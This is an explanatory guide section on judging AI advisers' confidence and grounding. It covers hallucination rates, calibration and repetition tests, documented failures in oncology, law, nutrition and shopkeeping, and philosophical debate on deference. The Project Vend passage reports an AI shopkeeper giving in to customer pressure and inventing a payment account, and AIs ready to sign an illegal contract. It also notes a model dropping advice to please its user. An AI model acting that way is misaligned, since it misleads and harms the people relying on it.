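On the same questions, the leading models behave differently when they do not know the answer. A model's "hallucination rate" is how often it guesses when it does not know the correct answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, so Astra abstained in only about four in ten such cases. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a far lower rate for Google's model on the same benchmark. If both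 figures use the same definition, Gemini 4 Carbon almost always abstains when it does not know.

Astra answered more of the factual questions correctly than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2. A hospital that compared models by accuracy alone could choose one that answers many questions correctly but guesses at most of the others. A low rate of guessing isn't enough either, since a model could achieve it by always saying "I don't know." The hospital should record both how many questions each adviser answered and how many of those answers were right.

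These rates are for general factual questions. A model that abstains well on those may still guess about Ward 6. The hospital can test this by including some local questions the model has no way to answer.

### Ask for a figure that staff can score

"Fairly sure" can't be scored, so staff should ask for a percentage and state which outcome it refers to. For question A, about drugs for an unusual patient, this could be the chance that two senior doctors would accept the recommendation, since that is how the hospital will grade it. The human specialist should give percentages too.

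It is best to ask for the answer first and the model's confidence in it afterwards. Testoni and Calixto had each model reread the question and its own answer, then rate its certainty. Sun and colleagues also asked separately how sure the model was of its facts and of its reasoning. These ratings correlated imperfectly with confidence in the answer (0.49 to 0.92), so they can help locate the doubt. If a model is sure of its reasoning but not of its facts, staff may be able to look the facts up.

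Staff should also make it easy for the model to abstain. Using Kalai and colleagues' wording, they can tell it to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points and "I don't know" loses none. They can then check whether at least 90% of the answers it gives are right. They should repeat the test with a lower threshold and a smaller penalty, because a model that follows the instruction will then answer more questions.

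Another option is to have the model produce several answers and then choose from a list of them that includes "none of the above". In Kapikiran and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4.1 and Ministral, adding "none of the above" improved discrimination in 11 of 12 cases and barely affected accuracy. The wording may matter, so Artificial Analysis (2026) now uses ten phrasings of "I don't know" in its tests of models that choose from a list.

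### Repeat and rephrase the question

A model that knows an answer should give it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Of the 18 models tested, the five best got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. The best of them scored 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

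Some of that fall is arithmetic, because an adviser that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The researchers also started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the exam is harder for models than everyday easy questions. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved interpreting images, which matters more for reading scans than for choosing drugs.

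Still, the five best models could answer every group of questions at least some of the time. They didn't make the same mistakes every time, so someone who asked again would often have noticed a problem. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) describes a similar pattern with 161 questions about scientific images. Given three tries, models solved similar numbers of questions, but the top scorers were much more consistent. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right on all three tries for 103 questions.

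The hospital can turn this into a measure of confidence. Staff ask the same question ten times, in a new conversation each time so that the model cannot see its earlier answers. If it recommends the same drug nine times, its agreement is 90%. Testoni and Calixto used a related measure called entropy:

H = −Σ q ln q

Here q is the share of tries that gave a particular answer. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, a nine-to-one split gives 0.33, and an even split between two drugs gives 0.69. Across the models tested, this measure worked better than asking for a percentage.

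Staff should reword the question as well as repeat it. Artificial Analysis does this by reordering the options, swapping their labels and turning yes-or-no questions into their negatives. The substance of the correct answer must stay the same. If someone rewords a question about a patient and leaves out her kidney disease, the adviser may be right to change its recommendation.

A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o their questions five times, fewer than 2% of the answers changed in each round, even though GPT-4o was wrong about a third of the time. Repeating the questions would have caught very few of those errors. Repetition is most useful for catching random slips and arbitrary guesses. For instance, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates.

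### Correct the figures with local results

With enough graded answers, staff can replace the adviser's stated confidence with its measured accuracy. In the earlier example, they would leave the textbook answers at 90% and mark the local ones down to 60%. The Brier score over all 100 questions would improve from 0.21 to 0.165. Marking every answer down to the overall accuracy of 75% would improve it only to 0.188.

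Correcting by type also improves discrimination. The AUROC rises from 50%, when every answer had the same confidence, to 70%, because textbook answers now have higher figures than local ones. Within the local questions it is still 50%, so although staff now know that about four in ten of those answers are wrong, the confidence figures don't help them tell which ones.

If an adviser states different levels of confidence, staff can group its answers to each type of question into two or three broad confidence bands and use the accuracy in each. They should not use many narrow bands, because with few answers in each, luck alone can produce large gaps between confidence and accuracy. Even a perfectly calibrated adviser with 100 answers spread evenly over ten bands would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 10 points on average. The 60% accuracy on the local questions is also a rough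 estimate. With 30 right out of 50, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, but that range still rules out the 90% that the adviser stated.

Staff should work out the correction on one set of cases and test it on another, since any correction looks good on the cases that produced it. Testoni and Calixto did this when looking for a method that took less computation than asking every question ten times. They used 40% of their questions to work out how to predict whether an answer was right from three features of the model's written reasoning: its length, the number of questions it contained, and how often the word "Wait" appeared. On the other 60%, the method worked almost as well as asking each question ten times. A hospital can try the same thing if its model shows its full reasoning, though many commercial products show only a summary.

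The correction applies to one model, one set of instructions and one type of question. The hospital can quickly build one for question B from past patients, and one for question A once doctors have graded a few hundred answers. There will never be enough mergers to build one for question C, whether to merge the wards. If the model or a consultant estimates that the merger has an 80% chance of success, the hospital has no record to correct that number with and should not let it influence the decision.

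## Recognise a confident answer that lacks grounding, and supply what is missing

A hospital can correct an adviser's confidence only after grading many of its answers. Someone with a single question has no such record and has to judge from the answer itself. Four documented errors, from cancer care, law, nutrition and shopkeeping, show what to look for. In each case the adviser was good at something, which is partly why people believed it.

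### Watson's advice on cancer

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by beating two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which takes skill at finding facts in a large body of text. IBM then sold hospitals Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, found that a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, had taught Watson which treatment to recommend for which kind of patient. Watson also searched the medical literature, but its recommendations came from this training, which passed on the doctors' preferences and did not use information about which patients had survived.

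Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended this by saying that the hospital's vast experience was the next best thing to randomised trials, and that he wanted to share it with doctors who rarely see certain cancers. This is a good reason to ask for Sloan Kettering's opinion, but the opinion may not suit a hospital with different patients and budget. Doctors abroad complained that the advice favoured American patients and methods. When a Danish hospital compared Watson's recommendations with its own doctors', the two agreed only about 33% of the time, and the hospital decided not to buy it.

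In 2018 STAT reported that internal slides presented the year before by IBM's deputy chief health officer included several unsafe recommendations from Watson. Nextgov's *IBM Watson AI Recommended Unsafe Cancer Treatments* (2018) describes a case in which a patient was already bleeding severely and Watson recommended a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. According to Fortune (2018), the report attributed the unsafe recommendations to training on hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data. IBM disputed this account, and nobody reported that a patient was harmed.

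Watson's advice looked sound partly because it often matched what doctors already thought. IBM advertised a study in which Watson's recommendations matched those of an Indian hospital's tumour board about 90% of the time. But agreement shows only that a system can reproduce current practice. Watson also displayed journal articles beside its recommendations, even though the recommendations were not based on those articles. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a senior doctor was telling patients that Watson gave them a "worldwide consultation".

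Any oncologist who knew about the bleeding could have caught that error. But hospitals with fewer specialists relied on Watson more, so mistakes were presumably most likely to get through where the fewest people could spot them. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient. Healthcare Dive reports that a doctor at Jupiter told IBM they could not use the product for most cases. MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, spent $60 million on its own Watson-based adviser before shelving it. IBM describes that as a separate project.

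### Invented cases in court

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had always practised in state courts and was unfamiliar with the federal law on whether a bankruptcy pauses the deadline for such claims. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him cases that did not exist.

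Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes the decisions ChatGPT invented as superficially similar to real ones. ChatGPT was good at the form of a legal opinion, but it had no way to look up what courts had actually decided. One invented decision, *Varghese*, had a docket number, a citation and the names of real judges, and it cited other decisions that did not exist either. A reader with no legal training could have noticed that its text made little sense. It begins with a claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight.

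Schwartz had his own warning when he searched for the full text of *Varghese* and could not find it, but he assumed that it was unpublished or hard to access. Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the brief, checked only the style because he had trusted Schwartz's work for 25 years. Avianca's lawyers caught the error by looking up the citations. Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered the lawyers to write to the judges whose names were on the fake opinions. He noted that the record would have looked quite different if they had owned up promptly.

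That was in June 2023. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about invented material. It held an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly attributes the fall to better models and tools, and thinks the total is small, all things considered.

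He may be right, but the database can include only the errors that a court noticed, and some are noticed late. Charlotin reports that in April 2026 a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist. His entries for the same month also include cases in which lawyers had used products made for the profession, such as CoCounsel and Lexis+.

Penalties range from a warning, which is common for people who represent themselves, to the end of a career:

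- In December 2025 a federal judge in Oregon ordered two lawyers to pay $110,000 in fines and fees, the ABA Journal reports. Their briefs in a family dispute over a winery contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) adds that they had not run the citations through a citator, a standard tool for checking whether a case exists and is still good law.
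- A New York lawyer lost the case itself as a penalty for false citations and then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
- On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended a lawyer indefinitely for dishonesty about four invented cases, along with other violations, as described in Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

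A lawyer can also mislead a court by misdescribing real cases. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted that he had not checked citations after revising a brief with AI. He then filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of what the cases had decided. Someone who checked only that the cases existed would have found nothing wrong.

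### A substitute for salt

In 2025 doctors reported on a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early 20th century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced salt with sodium bromide for three months. His blood bromide reached 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

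According to *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the doctors never saw the conversation and cannot say exactly what ChatGPT told the patient. They infer from the dates that he used version 3.5 or 4.0. He told them he had read that bromide can replace chloride, and they think the answer was probably about other uses, such as cleaning. Nobody knows whether he mentioned food or whether ChatGPT warned him, so the case doesn't show that ChatGPT recommended eating bromide.

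The doctors then asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. They presume a medical professional would have asked why.

If the man got a similar answer, its chemistry was sound, because chloride and bromide are closely related and one can replace the other in some products. But the answer lacked one fact about his situation, that he planned to eat the bromide. He had studied nutrition at college, so he may have felt able to judge the idea himself. A pharmacist could have stopped him with one question. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* quotes OpenAI's terms of use, which tell people not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice. That warning does little for someone who doesn't realise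 he is asking a medical question.

### A shop run by Claude

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The AI, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. It was good at research, and quickly found two suppliers when someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk. It also refused orders for harmful items. But Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, because the shop lost money.

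Claudius lost the most money on metal cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. Offering them looked like good service. Customers noticed some of the mistakes and told Claudius. One pointed out that it was charging $3 for a Coke Zero beside a fridge where staff could get one free, but it did not change the price. Another asked why it gave Anthropic employees a discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius accepted the point and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

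Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a later phase with newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5), better tools and stricter procedures. The shop's loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

| What was missing | First phase | Later phase |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of the goods | Claudius quoted prices without research | The inventory always showed what it had paid, and it had to check prices and delivery times before quoting |
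| A way to collect payment | For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had invented | A tool created payment links, so it could collect money before ordering |
| Records of customers and orders | Its own notes | Software for tracking customers, suppliers and deliveries |
| Resistance to pressure | Customers talked it into discounts and free goods | Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
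| Knowing whom to believe | It gave people discounts because others had received them | It accepted one employee's claim, without evidence, that a whole department had voted the same way |
| Knowing which laws apply | Little sign of a problem | It was ready to sign an illegal contract and offered a wage below the legal minimum |

Anthropic had little trouble supplying facts and records. It counts the compulsory checks among its most effective changes, and compares them to the procedures that help a company's staff avoid repeating mistakes. But it changed the models, tools and instructions at the same time, and its own staff also grew tired of pressing for discounts, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

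The remaining gaps were harder to fill with a database. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and a second AI, which Anthropic had installed as its manager, were both ready to agree until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Neither AI had asked whether the deal was legal. The law is easy to look up, so a lack of information was probably not the problem. The manager had many of the same blind spots as Claudius because it ran on the same model, and it approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Current models are considerably stronger and might recognise the onion problem, but a person who knew the field caught it immediately and needed only one message to point it out.

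### Four warning signs

These cases suggest four signs a non-specialist can look for. A sound answer can show any of them, so they are reasons to check an answer rather than reject it.

**The adviser asks nothing about local conditions.** If the right answer would be different for another person or at another hospital, and the adviser has not asked about the difference, its answer is generic. This sign means little if the person has already supplied the facts. The direct evidence for it is also thin, and comes mainly from the doctors' one question to ChatGPT 3.5, which is now an old model. OpenAI's HealthBench grades whether models seek missing context, but that doesn't show that answers given without asking are wrong more often.

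**Nobody can trace the details.** This sign has the most evidence behind it. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented ones. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. The audit shows that invented references are common and detectable, but it did not measure how often the rest of such a paper is wrong. A source that nobody can find is a strong warning. If the source does exist, the reader should still open it and find the passage that supports the claim, because existence alone is only weak reassurance, as the Delaware brief shows.

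If looking up a source is difficult, a quicker check is to ask the AI several times who wrote it and compare the answers. In 2023 Ayush Agrawal and colleagues tried this on language models, using references the models themselves had produced. The answers tended to agree when the reference was real and to vary when it was invented.

**The answer changes when someone rewords the question.** Researchers have tested this fairly thoroughly on exam questions and puzzles, and answers that change are more likely to be wrong. They have tested it much less on advice that depends on local facts, and nobody seems to have tried it in any of the four cases. A manager can ask the model in one new conversation why the hospital should merge two wards, and in another why it should keep them separate. If both answers are equally confident, the model is following the wording of the question.

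**The adviser sounds equally sure about settled and thinly studied matters.** *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?* (McNeil, 2026) cites a study of 1,567 treatments and other health measures in reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Only about one in ten had high-certainty evidence for its main outcome, and more than half had evidence of low or very low certainty. An adviser that sounds sure about all of them must be overstating the evidence for many.

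McNeil argues that chatbots give confident answers that lack grounding, and describes a test that put 50 health questions to each of five free chatbots. About a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic, compared with about two thirds of those on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. The chatbots declined to answer only twice in 250 tries. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) describes what appears to be the same test and reports that a fifth of all answers were "highly problematic".

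This is weaker support than it seems, because every question had a clear answer in the evidence. The chatbots were right to attempt them all, and the test did not measure how they handle questions that science has not settled. The questions were also worded to push the chatbots towards wrong answers, and the models date from 2025. Still, the test shows that chatbots' accuracy can vary a lot between topics while their willingness to answer stays the same.

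Watson marked its top recommendation in green. When its trainers met to teach it about bladder cancer, one pointed out that some choices had no trial to support them, but they still had to pick a colour. A doctor who saw green could not tell whether a large trial supported the treatment or a few specialists preferred it. Someone without medical training can look for the same fault by asking the adviser about one matter they know is settled and one they know is disputed, then comparing how confident the answers sound.

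### Supply what is missing, cheapest first

A warning sign often points to something the person asking can provide. The evidence that providing it helps comes mostly from Project Vend and from the San Francisco hospital that kept revising its instructions to Claude, and neither was a controlled experiment. But the quickest remedies take minutes, so they are worth trying without proof that they work.

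**It helps to state the local facts and what the answer is for.** For question A, about drugs for an unusual patient, a doctor would give the patient's kidney function, allergies and current medicines, and say which drugs the pharmacy stocks. The purpose matters as much as these facts, because "What can replace chloride in my food?" is a different question from "What can replace chloride?" People often don't know which facts matter, so it also helps to tell the model to ask for any it needs before answering, and to list its assumptions.

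If the model recommends merging the wards, the manager can ask which facts would reverse that advice. If the reply is that a merger would be unwise when both wards are usually full in winter, she can look up whether they are. If the reply contains only generalities, such as poor communication, the advice probably isn't based on anything about her hospital. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that a similar technique, asking people to consider the opposite conclusion, reduced bias more than telling them to be fair. It may not work as well for AI models.

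The list of facts comes from the same adviser as the advice, so it can have the same gaps. Claudius and its manager might not have mentioned the onion law. It is safer to also ask directly which laws, rules or contracts could forbid the plan. The manager asking for advice should also word her questions neutrally, because a model that drops its advice at the first objection may only be trying to please her. Claudius, for example, readily agreed that its discounts made no sense, then went back to offering them.

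**Attaching the records** may take an hour for a few documents, or weeks if the hospital has to approve access to patients' data. For the ward merger, useful records would include staff rotas, bed occupancy and incident reports from both wards. They show what happened on the wards, which may differ from what the manager remembers. Outdated or incomplete documents can mislead a model, so staff should check the dates and ask it to quote the line that supports each important claim. The quotes let staff see whether the records shaped the advice, which Watson's users could not tell from the journal articles on their screens.

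**A practitioner can review the premises.** The model lists the assumptions behind its advice in short sentences, such as "nurses on either ward can care for patients from both". An experienced nurse marks each one true, false or uncertain. This takes her much less time than assessing the whole plan. It also draws on knowledge she might never have thought to write down, because recognising a false statement is easier than listing everything she knows about a ward.

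The reviewer needs experience of the particular task and has to check the substance. LoDuca was an experienced lawyer, but he read the brief for style. A second AI can help find errors, but it is a poor replacement for the nurse, especially if it runs on the same model as the adviser.

**A small trial** takes the most effort, but it can reveal problems nobody thought to ask about. Anthropic learned a lot about AI shopkeepers from a trial that put only the contents of a fridge at risk. The Danish hospital's comparison was also a small trial, although disagreement with its doctors could not show who was right. For the ward merger, the hospital could combine the two wards' night shifts for a month. It should decide beforehand what it will measure and what would make it stop early, such as a rise in falls or unanswered calls.

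The people in a trial can make its results too favourable. Anthropic's staff eventually lost interest in tricking Claudius, which made the shop easier to run. Anthropic then handed the system to reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, who found new ways to get things free. A hospital that tries out the merged night shift with volunteers should repeat the trial with nurses who did not volunteer.

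## Set the weight when the AI and the specialist disagree

Two good advisers can still disagree after staff have given both of them the facts. Suppose a doctor asks question A, about which of two drugs suits a patient with an unusual combination of conditions. The generalist model recommends one drug and the specialist the other, and the doctor can't tell from their reasons who is right. She could adopt one adviser's answer outright, which philosophers call preemption, or weigh both answers along with her own knowledge, which they call the total-evidence view.

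### The argument from track records

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended preemption in a 2012 book. On this view, if a person judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing an authority than by working out the answer herself, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons. She still has those reasons but doesn't use them. Zagzebski compares this to stopping at a red light because the law requires it. The driver may also be in a hurry or worried about a fine, but neither affects the decision.

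Her main argument, from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, is that mixing your own judgment with a better one makes you less accurate. Suppose a specialist is right on 90 of 100 choices between two drugs, a junior doctor is right on 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 34 choices, and the specialist will be right on 27 of those. The junior doctor will get 90 right if she always follows the specialist, but only 80 if she sides with the specialist in half of their disagreements and can't tell which half to pick.

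Zagzebski also cites experiments in which people and rats guess whether a light will flash red or green. When it flashes green 75% of the time, rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only about 75% of the time, so they are right about 63% of the time.

### Objections to preemption

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that the argument at most supports always following the authority, not setting one's own reasons aside. A junior doctor also gets 90 right if she weighs everything but gives the specialist's opinion enough weight to decide every case.

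Lackey adds that some policies would do better than always following the authority, such as following it unless one is certain it is wrong. In the example, the junior doctor is right and the specialist wrong on seven choices. If she correctly overrules the specialist on three of these and wrongly on one other choice, she gets 92 right. But making exceptions helps only if she is right in more than half of them. Feeling certain is not a reliable sign that she is right, as Kahneman learned when he assessed officer candidates.

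Another objection is about absurd advice. Zagzebski considers a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and replies that the patient can stop regarding the physician as an authority. Lackey points out that the advice seems absurd only in light of other things the patient knows, so the patient has to weigh the advice against that knowledge after all.

Lackey's most relevant objection is that preemption gives no clear guidance when two authorities disagree. If each one's opinion replaces all other reasons, the doctor has no reason left for choosing between them. A defender of preemption could say that the doctor should suspend judgment, but she still has to prescribe something.

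Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, argues that an authority may not have considered a layperson's reasons. He retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who had once trained as a pilot. Bocheński carefully planned a long flight and decided to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, and left without explaining. Bocheński did as he was told. The instructor may well have been right, but he doesn't seem to have known the reasons for Bocheński's plan.

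Jäger also describes Katherine Dormandy's argument about cases where the authority agrees with you. If the doctor already has a good reason to choose a drug, and the specialist then recommends it, preemption requires her to stop relying on her own reason. Dormandy argues that the doctor's reason and the specialist's recommendation together support the choice better than the recommendation alone. Defenders of preemption object that this may count the same reason twice, since the specialist has probably considered it already. Jäger answers that it is still informative to learn that an expert found the reason convincing.

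Following an authority can also defeat the purpose of asking. A teacher usually wants pupils to understand where their reasoning went wrong, which they can't do if they just replace it with the teacher's conclusion. Lange (2026) similarly argues that complete deference to conversational AI in psychotherapy would undermine the self-knowledge and critical reflection that therapy is meant to develop. For question A, accuracy matters more because the patient mainly needs the right drug.

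### A narrower kind of preemption

In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited version of preemption that doesn't depend on track records. When a layperson learns what an authority believes, she usually has reason to think the authority has already evaluated her evidence better than she could, so her own evaluation loses its force.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, compares this to seeing red objects and then learning that they are under a red light. Looking at them again, however carefully, won't help. His version of the argument applies only under three conditions:

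- The layperson has no reason to think that she has evidence about the question that the expert lacks.
- She has no reason to think that the expert's judgment rests on something outside the expert's field.
- She has no reason to think that the same evidence could rationally support more than one answer.

Grundmann thinks these conditions usually hold when a layperson consults an expert. They hold less often when a doctor consults an AI model about her own patient, because she has examined the patient and the model has only what someone has typed in. On Grundmann's view, she can still use anything she learned from the examination that the model's advice doesn't take into account.

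The two views differ less in practice than they seem to. On both, the doctor can use a fact that the adviser missed. If a fact is in every textbook, the adviser has almost certainly considered it, so even on the total-evidence view she should give it little extra weight.

Constantin and Grundmann make another exception for claims that a layperson can check just as well as the expert. An astronomer can predict when a comet will become visible, but on that night anyone can look. They say the question is then outside the astronomer's area of authority. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would lose authority on the question even if the layperson looked up and saw the comet. Either way, the doctor should trust a blood test over anyone's prediction of its result.

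### How a novice can choose between experts

Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert herself. He discusses five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, what other experts think of their competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

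The arguments are hard for a novice to use because she often can't tell whether the premises are true. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise. He is more wary of quick, smooth replies, which may only show skill at debating. Such replies are even weaker evidence when they come from an AI model, which can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection in seconds. The doctor would do better to show each adviser the other's reasons and see whether either points to a fact she can look up.

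Credentials carry weight because other experts have judged that the holder knows the field. The closest equivalent for an AI model is a benchmark score, which mostly measures explicit knowledge and reasoning.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A generalist model receives no consulting fees, but it has learned from a literature that includes industry-funded studies, so it may have the same bias as a specialist who has read them.

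Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. He argues that novices can grade some answers they couldn't have worked out themselves, because some questions become easy later. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. Question B, about readmissions, can be checked in the same way within 30 days. Question A can be checked only in part, because nobody sees how the patient would have done on the other drug.

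Goldman admits that novices often can't get this evidence. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to research how often each expert witness has been right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic about whether novices in such cases will reliably reach a better justified judgment. This is a serious problem for a patient at home with two conflicting answers, but less so for a hospital, which can test both advisers on its own cases and ask its doctors to grade the answers.

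Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI model is enough like a human expert to be compared with one in this way. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of authority without being an expert, and that it may count as both an expert and a scientific instrument. The doctor can compare how often each adviser is right without settling this question.

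### When to stop deferring to an AI

Lange's 2025 account was written for AI systems that already have a good record in their field. By default, the user defers to such a system. Lange gives four grounds for withholding or reconsidering that deference, and all of them could apply to question A:

- **Domain mismatch.** The question is outside the field in which the system has proved itself. The model may have done well on common combinations of conditions, while this patient's combination is rare.
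- **Signs of unreliability.** The system shows a bias or keeps making the same error. For instance, staff may have noticed that it often overlooks kidney function.
- **A conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- **New evidence.** The user has a reason that the system probably didn't consider. The doctor may know that the patient stopped taking a similar drug last year because it made her dizzy, although nobody wrote this down.

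The first and last grounds closely match two of Grundmann's conditions, even though Grundmann defends preemption and Lange rejects it. Lange calls his account a total-evidence view, but under it a user who has none of these grounds defers, so the account is close to preemption with exceptions.

If the doctor has new evidence, Lange suggests that she either give it to the AI and ask again or weigh it against the AI's answer herself. Asking again is often the quickest way to end a disagreement, if she states the evidence neutrally and doesn't reveal which drug she prefers.

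When a comparably reliable specialist disagrees with the AI, the doctor has reason not to defer to the AI automatically, but the disagreement doesn't settle which drug to prescribe. To choose, she needs to estimate how likely each adviser is to be right about this question.

### Does a record in one field count in another?

The AI's record may come from questions that differ from the one in dispute. Jäger notes that authority normally holds only within a field, so an expert on viruses has no special authority on plumbing. But the name of the field is only a rough guide, and Grundmann draws the boundary partly by method. An astronomer is better than other people at calculating when a comet will return, but no better at seeing whether it is in the sky, although both questions are about comets.

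An AI's track record should carry over to questions that need the same method and the same kind of evidence. If the AI has chosen well between drugs for common combinations of conditions, that is some reason to trust its choice for a rare combination, because both tasks involve combining published findings. It is a much weaker reason to trust the AI's prediction of whether the patient will remember to take a drug four times a day, even though that question is also about drugs.

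A record in mathematics is even less direct evidence. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others, so a model that leads in mathematics will probably do well in medicine compared with other models. But the doctor can't infer from this whether it will be right 90% or 60% of the time. The model has to be tested in medicine to find that out, and an excellent record elsewhere is a good reason to run the test.

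### A simple rule for question A

The doctor can allow for this uncertainty by using two reliability figures for the AI. Suppose that the hospital's tests found these results:

- The AI is right 90% of the time on questions for which it has the necessary grounding.
- It is right 55% of the time on other questions, which is little better than tossing a coin between two drugs.
- The specialist is right 82% of the time on both kinds.

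The doctor can't be sure which kind of question this is. From the sorting tests and warning signs, she puts the chance that the AI has the necessary grounding at 0.7. Its overall reliability on a question like this is then

a = 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.795

or 79.5%. She also assumes that one of the two drugs is right, that each seemed equally likely before she asked anyone, and that the advisers' errors are independent. In 1,000 such questions, she would expect these results:

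| | Specialist right | Specialist wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 652 | 143 |
| **AI wrong** | 168 | 37 |

The advisers disagree on 311 questions, and the AI is right on 143 of them, or 46%. The doctor should therefore lean slightly towards the specialist. When the advisers agree, their answer is right on 652 of 689 questions, or about 95%.

The general formula for the AI's chance of being right when the two disagree is

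P = a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + (1 − a)s]

where a is the AI's reliability and s is the specialist's. P is above 50% whenever a is greater than s, so with equal costs the rule is to follow the adviser who is more reliable on this kind of question. The AI's reliability reaches the specialist's 82% when the chance of grounding is about 0.77.

| Chance that the AI has the grounding | AI's reliability | AI right when they disagree | Shared answer right when they agree |
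|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 72.5% | 37% | 92% |
| 0.7 | 79.5% | 46% | 95% |
| 0.77 | 82% | 50% | 95% |
| 0.9 | 86.5% | 58% | 97% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 66% | 98% |

Even if the doctor is certain that the AI has the grounding it needs, the AI is right in only about two thirds of its disagreements with the specialist. An adviser who is right 90% of the time overall is much less likely to be right when a good specialist disagrees.

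The disagreement is also a sign that the AI may lack grounding, because an AI without grounding disagrees with the specialist more often. In this example, the chance that the AI has grounding falls from 70% to 55% once the doctor learns that they disagree. The formula already accounts for this drop, so if she also lowers her estimate before using it, she counts the disagreement twice.

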